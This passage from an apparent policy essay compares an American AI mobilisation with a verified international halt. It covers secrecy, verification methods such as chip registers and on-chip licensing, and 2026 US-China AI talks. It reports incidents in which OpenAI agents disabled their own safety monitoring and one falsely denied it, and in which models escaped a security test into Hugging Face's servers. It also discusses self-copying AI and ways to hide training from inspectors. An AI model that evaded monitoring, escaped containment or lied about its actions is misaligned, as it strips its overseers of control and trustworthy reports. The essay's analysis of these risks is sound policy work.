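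The danger of a deliberate attack shrinks the most, since a government that expects to survive coming second has less reason to risk a war. But that government will act on its own forecast, and Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for deterrence than AGI's actual effects. A president who privately expected a modest lead but publicly promised dominance could still frighten Beijing into attacking. In the Perry World House volume, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, describes another route to war. In a "flash war", named after the stock market's flash crash of 2010, automated forces respond to one another and escalate before any human can intervene. Military AI well short of superintelligence could start one.

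Loss of control does not require a decisive advantage either. Fearon says he has no considered view on this danger, and his reasons for doubting that one state could conquer another give little reassurance about it. Nuclear threats work on governments because governments have cities to lose, but an AI system that had copied itself to computers in many countries would have no cities, and it could do enormous harm without defeating an army. A nuclear arsenal also would not protect citizens from their own rulers. A president who could replace soldiers, police and officials with obedient machines could dominate citizens without being able to disarm China.

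The benefit of winning, on the other hand, is much smaller than it first appears. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that losing is much less frightening if the winner cannot dominate everyone and the losers can catch up. Fearon thinks the greatest military benefit may go to whichever country uses AI to make its arms industry more efficient, and that this depends more on politics and organisation than on having the best model. Katzke and Futerman likewise distinguish a general lead in technology from a race to superintelligence.

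The critique therefore does not prove that racing is self-defeating for someone who expects a large but limited advantage. Such a person has good reason to compete, especially in using existing AI, but much less reason to rush to build systems that nobody yet knows how to control. Taiwan is the hardest case because a temporary lead might decide a war there. Even so, Fearon recommends making American missile forces in the region harder to find and destroy, which does not require superintelligence.

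### Evidence on control from 2026

Anyone weighing these dangers needs to know how much time there is to solve the control problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on the pace of progress inside a leading company. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

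According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's progress had become 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the result may not hold for messier work. But Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

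A doubling is far short of the tenfold speed-up Aschenbrenner expects, but it already makes a short lead worth more. A rival six months behind Anthropic would be about a year behind by 2025 standards. The estimate concerns speed and does not show that anyone is losing control. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

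Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it might help other developers go faster. Competition between companies led to this secrecy without any government project. In August the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two, with a higher figure also plausible.

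OpenAI's published incidents are more direct evidence about control. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) put the total at 19 by mid-October. Later that month, OpenAI described two more cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that the company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

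These cases show that capable agents sometimes act against their developers' wishes and hide it, but not how often, because OpenAI chose what to publish and nobody outside the company knows how many tasks went normally. OpenAI caught these agents, which is reassuring, but it could not have published cases it missed. None of the incidents was a full loss of control, since people could still stop the systems.

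Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies could safely release their strongest models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November that drew on more than two dozen sources. Sources said these systems were difficult and sometimes impossible to contain even in internal tests, according to a summary of the report, *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can* (Faisal, 2026). Staff were debating whether to keep future models inside the company, sell narrower products or stop training more powerful ones. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

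Anonymous accounts of secret systems are hard to evaluate. The sources may not be typical of their colleagues, and some insiders think engineers can fix the problem. But the sources are describing systems they know, at some risk to their careers, and the companies did not dismiss the concern in their replies. Keeping the best models internal would also create a milder version of the danger at home, since a few people could use AI that no one else could buy or examine.

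There is also evidence that competition weakens caution. Brundage reported in 2025 that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to relax safeguards if competitors did. Outside testers often had days or weeks to examine a new model, whereas companies had sometimes delayed the release of earlier models for months. OpenAI's September pause is evidence to the contrary. The evidence from 2026 as a whole shows that loss of control is a practical engineering problem that developers have not solved, but we cannot infer from it how likely a catastrophe is.

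### What each response costs in liberty

The atomic bomb project kept secrets from the people who were supposed to oversee it. As a senator, Harry Truman led a committee that investigated military spending, and in 1943 Stimson persuaded him to leave the project alone. Truman did not receive a full briefing until 25 April 1945, thirteen days after he became president. That July about 70 scientists signed a petition by Szilard against using the bomb on Japan before the country had a chance to surrender on published terms, but the petition never reached Truman.

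After the war, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which McMahon sponsored, strengthened democratic control by moving the programme from the army to a civilian commission. But it also made the government the owner of all fissile material in the country. Most information about making or using that material became secret by default, even if a private citizen had worked it out without seeing a government document. In the worst cases, a person who passed on such information could be executed. Because Congress did not know about the Quebec Agreement, Aschenbrenner's model for working with allies, when it passed the law, the act also ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain, which went on to build its own bomb.

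Secrecy also helped officials act against dissenters. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission took away Oppenheimer's security clearance after a closed hearing. Most of the charges concerned his Communist friends and relatives and his dealings with security officers, but they also included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The government's lawyer used classified documents that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see, and the FBI had listened in on Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers. The panel found him loyal but recommended against him by two to one. The commission agreed by four to one, with Smyth dissenting. It said it was judging his character and associations rather than his advice, but other scientists could see what might happen to someone who had advised against a weapon. The Energy Department voided the decision in 2022, decades after Oppenheimer's death.

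A Manhattan Project for AI could repeat all of this on a larger scale, since many more people work on AI than worked on nuclear physics in 1940. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that secrecy would prevent the public debate needed to deal with AI's social dangers. A defender of the Project can reply that private companies already keep their most important results secret, and that voters cannot dismiss a chief executive. A government programme would at least answer to an elected president and a few members of Congress. This is a fair point about who should be in charge, but it doesn't justify hurrying.

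Restraint could also reduce liberty, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom shows by how much in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear weapon from cheap, common materials. Among millions of people able to destroy a city, a few would have done it.

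Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. States would need to be able to stop almost any individual from causing a catastrophe, and some form of global governance would need to be able to stop states from doing so. To show what such policing might involve, he imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, which AI monitors for forbidden activity. He does not recommend building this system and recognises that a tyrant could use it to stay in power for ever.

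A ban on superintelligence would need nothing like this at first, because inspectors could concentrate on a small number of chip factories and very large data centres. But as algorithms improved, a dangerous system would need fewer chips. Suppose it needs 100,000 chips today and algorithms improve about threefold a year, the rate Aschenbrenner assumes for human researchers. After four years it would need about 1,000 chips, and after ten it would need one or two. Governments could slow this down by restricting research, but they would then have to police ideas as well as machines. A ban meant to last for decades might therefore lead to surveillance of ordinary computers.

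The ban would also need somebody to enforce it. An international body with the power to inspect any building and shut down any computer would be hard to hold to account, and harder still if it had the only advanced AI. Katzke and Futerman worry about a few Americans having unchecked power, and the same worry applies to a few international officials. Splitting the authority between rival governments, each able to block the other, would reduce this risk but slow the response to cheating.

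Mobilisation would therefore bring secrecy and concentrated power from the start, while a verified halt would begin with inspections of a few large companies and become more intrusive as the technology got cheaper. But if superintelligence became cheap enough for small groups to build, the winner of the race would also have to monitor everyone's computers, unless its own AI could defend against whatever those groups built. One government would then control this surveillance, with no rival strong enough to object.

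## Whether an agreement could be checked and whether the United States and China would keep it

An international halt would need a way for governments to check on each other, and arms control often fails at this point. In a 2020 paper that Katzke and Futerman build on, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman ask why rivals so rarely limit their weapons by treaty when both would save money by doing so. They argue that inspectors have to see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but not so much that they learn how to defeat it. An inspector who counts missiles, for example, also finds out where they are. Stalin had a similar objection to inspectors in 1946. When no level of access satisfies both sides, they go on paying for an arms race that neither wants.

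Vaynman and Tristan Volpe added in 2023 that the difficulty depends on the technology. Inspectors need less access if they can easily tell military uses from civilian ones, and inspections reveal less if the armed forces and the wider economy make little use of the technology. Both factors make a long-range missile in its silo easier to check than software, because the same program can serve a bank or an army and software runs almost everywhere.

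### Applying the theory to superintelligence

Katzke and Futerman accept that AI as a whole fails both tests, and they do not think a treaty covering all of it could work. They are more hopeful about a treaty covering only superintelligence. When they wrote in December 2024, the most advanced systems came from the largest data centres, and they expected a superintelligence project to stand out in the same way. No country would depend on superintelligence yet, so inspectors could look for it without learning much about a country's economy or army. A government could protect other secrets by keeping its military AI in separate buildings from those it used for training. They also expect states to accept losing a few secrets, because they think a race would be much worse.

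An agreement would be hard to check because the systems that might lead to superintelligence are already in wide use. Claude writes software for Anthropic's customers and also leads part of the company's own research, and an inspector looking at a rack of chips could not tell which job they were running. An inspector who read a company's training code to make sure it was harmless could also learn the algorithms that Aschenbrenner wanted to keep from China.

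A ban on all new training runs above a certain size would be easier to check than a ban on AI systems doing AI research. Inspectors would only have to find a run to establish a violation, whatever its purpose, while the narrower ban would require them to read what the systems were working on. Acheson and Lilienthal's advisers wanted a similar rule for uranium, under which any national mine would be a violation. Plan A starts with a rule of this kind, a stop to all new training. But a broad ban also stops useful work, so governments will ask for exceptions, and each exception gives inspectors something new to examine.

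After that first stop, Plan A relies on "total research transparency", in the AI Futures Project's phrase. Countries could follow one another's research and enforce limits on it, and secret work at the frontier would break the deal. This removes much of Coe and Vaynman's problem, because a state that publishes its algorithms has fewer secrets for inspectors to take, but the leading country would have to give up the secrets it has most reason to protect.

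### What each check would find

Satellites can photograph a large data centre during construction, and infrared sensors can detect its waste heat. Electricity use is another clue. An AI chip of the kind Nvidia sold in 2023 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the server and the cooling, so a cluster of 100,000 needs about 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. Katzke and Futerman point out that this monitoring does not require a state to reveal any secrets, because its rivals can do it already.

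Satellite images cannot show what a data centre's chips are computing, and they may miss smaller sites. A cluster of 10,000 chips needs about 14 megawatts, which a large factory could use without attracting attention. Outside estimates suggest that training GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 10,000 chips could do this in about two months. A hidden site of that size could therefore repeat the most advanced training of 2023, though not that of 2026.

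A register would track the chips instead of the buildings. Only a few factories can make the most advanced chips, so officials could record each chip as it left the factory and later visit data centres to check a random sample. If an owner had diverted 1% of its chips, checking 300 would give them a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. But the register would miss chips sold before it began or made in a factory it did not cover. The second group is likely to grow as China builds up its own chip industry.

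To learn what the chips are doing, inspectors would have to enter the data centre or leave equipment there. They could compare the work a company reported with the work its chips could have done in that time, and ask about any difference. They could also have the company save copies of a model at intervals during training, then rerun a few randomly chosen intervals on a computer that both sides trusted. If the reported training did not turn one copy into the next, the company's report was false. The two sides could set the computer to show only a pass or a fail, which would protect the company's algorithms.

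These methods work best when training looks different from ordinary use, and the difference is shrinking. In the first stage of training, thousands of chips constantly exchange large amounts of data, so inspectors could prevent this stage by limiting the connections between groups of chips. But in reinforcement learning, the chips spend much of their time generating answers, just as they do for customers. Inspectors would also learn nothing about sites that a government had not declared.

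Chip makers could build some checks into the hardware. Timing a chip's reply to a coded signal can show roughly where the chip is, because signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip must be within about 200 kilometres of the sender. Chips could also keep a record of their use, or stop working unless they received a new licence every few weeks. Older chips lack these features, and a state with good engineers might be able to disable them on chips it holds. Requiring licences also gives power to whoever issues them. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied there were any.

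Whistle-blowers might also expose a secret project, which would need engineers, electricians and managers, and a treaty could offer them asylum and money. If 1,000 people knew of a project, and each independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of talking in a given year, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. The chance could be much lower in a police state, where they would all fear the same punishment and so their decisions would not be independent. The Soviet bioweapons programme Biopreparat had existed for about 15 years before a defector described it to the West. The United States could therefore expect less help from Chinese whistle-blowers than China could expect from American ones.

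### How much checking is enough

Katzke and Futerman would combine several of these checks as a "defense in depth". If each of the five (satellites and power use, the register, inspections, on-chip measures and whistle-blowers) independently had a 30% chance of exposing a secret project within a year, there would be an 83% chance that at least one succeeded. But a project that used unregistered chips at an undeclared site would escape the register, the inspectors and the on-chip measures. The other two checks would together have a 51% chance of exposing it.

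These checks are still worth having. If an American official starts out 50% confident that China is complying, and nobody finds a violation in a year, the official should then be 67% confident with the 51% checks and 86% confident with the 83% checks. In one version of the trust dilemma, where the country left behind had to accept its rival's terms for ever, a government needed to be more than 72% confident before it held back. Katzke and Futerman are right that checks can be far from perfect and still make cooperation sensible, but in this case only the 83% checks would be good enough.

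Checking would also get harder over time. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would be more difficult if companies could spread training over many sites, or if better algorithms greatly reduced its scale. Researchers have already trained fairly small models on computers on several continents that shared their results only occasionally. A government could split 100,000 chips among 100 sites, each using about as much electricity as a hospital. But training would be slower, more people would know the secret, and the traffic between sites might reveal it.

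Better algorithms have none of these drawbacks for someone trying to cheat, and they steadily shrink the cluster that inspectors have to find. If research were open, inspectors would at least know how small a dangerous project could be. Even so, today's checks could probably support an agreement for some years, but not for decades unless they improve.

### Enforcement

The UN Security Council could not punish the United States or China, because each has a veto. Katzke and Futerman think there would be little need for punishment. If neither country wants to race unless the other does, the prospect of both racing should deter each from breaking the agreement, and so should the risk of war. They quote a 2023 article for *Time* in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". That threat might stop a small country,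 but few governments would risk nuclear war to destroy a data centre in the United States or China.

Katzke and Futerman's confidence depends on both governments continuing to believe that a race would be ruinous. An agreement meant to last ten years would have to survive at least two American presidential elections, and a president who thought the danger was a hoax would see China's restraint as an opportunity. Milder penalties would therefore be useful even between countries that had signed in good faith. The other signatories could cut off a violator's supply of chips and chip-making machines, suspend trade benefits or resume their own training runs.

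These penalties take time to work, so their value depends on how early the violation is discovered. Suppose the checks have a 10% chance each month of exposing a secret project. A project that needs three years to produce a dangerous lead would have about a 2% chance of staying hidden that long, while one that needs six months would have a 53% chance. Automated research shortens the time a cheat needs, which is a reason to reach an agreement before AI systems can do most of the research themselves.

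### Whether China is racing

Katzke and Futerman consider a lack of political will a greater obstacle than technology. American officials often assume that China lacks the will because it is already racing to superintelligence. The best evidence of such a race is the ambition of Chinese companies such as Zhipu. Tencent's chief AI scientist has called AI that improves itself "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs, whose impression is nonetheless that Chinese companies are starting to take AGI seriously, but not superintelligence. A specialist interviewed for the podcast *China's Not the Problem. We Are* also called the pursuit of something close to superintelligence a particularly American concern.

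The Chinese government seems to take loss of control more seriously than its public statements sometimes suggest. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers Anthropic's researchers were warning about. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), a column that urges both countries to slow down, Thorbecke notes that an official safety framework warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend. She also cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China. So many competing products look more like a crowded market than a single national project.

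None of this amounts to a state programme to build superintelligence, though a secret one might leave no public trace. Beijing might therefore give up little by promising not to build it. It would give up much more by stopping Chinese companies from automating AI research, because they hope automation will help them catch up. That automation could also produce a superintelligence that the government had never decided to build.

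The party journal *Qiushi* has published both warnings about AI and arguments for developing it. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a security test and got into Hugging Face's servers, apparently looking for material about the test. A commentary on *Qiushi*'s website compared them to an exam candidate who climbs out of the room to search the teacher's office for the answers. The writer called loss of control a real risk and blamed the American preference for letting the market lead, but insisted that refusing to develop AI was certainly not the answer.

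The *Qiushi* essay of 16 November went further, warning that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It said that in an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Two months earlier, China's Foreign Ministry had dismissed such fears.

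The essay is good evidence that human extinction is now an acceptable subject for Chinese officials to discuss, but much weaker evidence that China would agree to stop. It does not call for a slowdown. The warning takes up one sentence, after passages on deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, and the essay gives more space to poor countries' lack of access to AI. The Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" can also mean something looser, like a burst of intelligence. Jacquesthibs adds that some may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

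Its recommendations, which *Qiushi*'s website republished on 27 November, favour regulation alongside growth. Governments should keep AI under human control and set firm limits, but leave companies room to experiment and let each country choose its own rules. Because full agreement is out of reach for now, they should start with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief. Such projects may build trust, but a moratorium would have to begin with the most sensitive subject, and there may not be time to work up to it.

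The essay also accuses unnamed countries of stretching the idea of national security to cover AI and of repeatedly imposing export controls. It argues that this has damaged trust so badly that cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment can hardly advance. The accusation is self-serving, but it shows how American mobilisation can look from Beijing.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

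Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. After the May meeting, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising". The first definite results came during Xi's state visit of 23 to 25 September. China's record of them is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), and the American record is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives the two versions' wording on AI side by side.

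Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives China's account of the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the fullest American account the next day, and AsiaOne carried his remarks in a Reuters report, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
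|---|---|---|
| Talks (September) | The countries have set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and will next meet by November | The countries agree to set up an "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and will next meet in November |
| Emergencies (September) | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
| Military AI (November) | Humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, and AI may not carry out major military actions by itself | Not mentioned |
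| Safety (November) | Trump says the two agreed to "do some joint guardrails" | Xi says the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI's risks and keep AI under human control |

The American and Chinese accounts from September match on almost everything except what to call the technology. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House reported that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese record uses "AI" throughout. Trump uses "super intelligence" for every kind of AI, so the two governments could hold a Super Intelligence Dialogue for years without discussing superintelligence in the usual sense of AI far more capable than humans.

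If a Chinese model broke into an American company the way OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, officials in Washington might mistake it for an attack by the Chinese state. A quick message from Beijing through the incident channel could prevent a dangerous response, if Washington believed it. But Berkowitz points out that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough to report or how much each side would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

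Bessent described a more ambitious agenda on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be a sensible first step towards verification, because governments that test for the same dangers are more likely to agree on which systems to limit, and sharing a test method reveals much less than sharing a model. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

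The two accounts of Shenzhen differed on substance. Bessent called the understanding on military AI one of the trip's major achievements, but Xinhua's report does not mention it and presents the sentence on human control as Xi's statement rather than a joint agreement. Beijing may well accept the principle, since Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent's wording varied between "any" military decision and "major" operations, which could make a great difference in a war fought largely with drones. Neither government has explained how the arrangement would work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

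The pledge would also be very hard to check. A drone that waits for a person's approval to attack and one that attacks by itself can be the same machine with different software, so the technology fails Vaynman and Volpe's first test. And because the pledge concerns only how armies use AI, both countries could keep it while racing to build superintelligence.

### Chip controls in the same week

On Monday 16 November, three days before the meeting and on the day *Qiushi*'s essay appeared online, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new restrictions also covered chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent saw no conflict between the restrictions and the military understanding, which he said had "nothing to do with competition". He argued that American laboratories needed to stay ahead because that was the best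 defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using.

Controls on rented chips might eventually help inspectors, because they require data-centre owners to know who their customers are. But export controls also encourage China to make its own chips, which a register based on foreign factories would miss. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they could buy under licence, while China tried to develop its own. He thought China was probably many years behind. If he is right, the United States can still offer access to better chips in return for letting inspectors see where they go, though that offer will lose its value as Chinese chips improve.

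### Whether they would keep a stronger deal

An earlier agreement between the two countries is not encouraging. In September 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama promised that neither government would support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Security companies saw such attacks from China decline for a time, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. The agreement had no inspectors, and a government can easily deny responsibility for hackers. China may also doubt American commitments, because the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and let New START lapse without a replacement.

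The present understanding also depends heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump told Xi, "As long as you and I are in charge ..." Trump's term ends in January 2029, and the two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. The consultant George Chen told Ng that the two sides might prefer to build trust by starting with easier subjects, such as farm trade. That is close to *Qiushi*'s advice and has the same drawback.

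Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also "professed the value of AI for global competition". She thought this made it very difficult for them to take aggressive action together. Trump had told reporters earlier in September that "whoever wins with AI wins".

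The talks of 2026 have given the United States and China a way to discuss AI and, if they set up the channel properly, to warn each other of accidents. Neither government has accepted a limit on training or compute, or a definition of what it would agree not to build. They have not agreed to declare their chips, admit inspectors or penalise violations. An agreement to stop short of superintelligence would need all of these in some form, and no published account from either government mentions negotiations on any of them.

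Britain has proposed a broader forum. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and his office announced that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Independent checks would go beyond anything Washington and Beijing have announced, but they would need the consent of both, and the proposal sets no limit on how capable AI may become. Before Britain takes over, Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Reuters expects them to settle business on tariffs.
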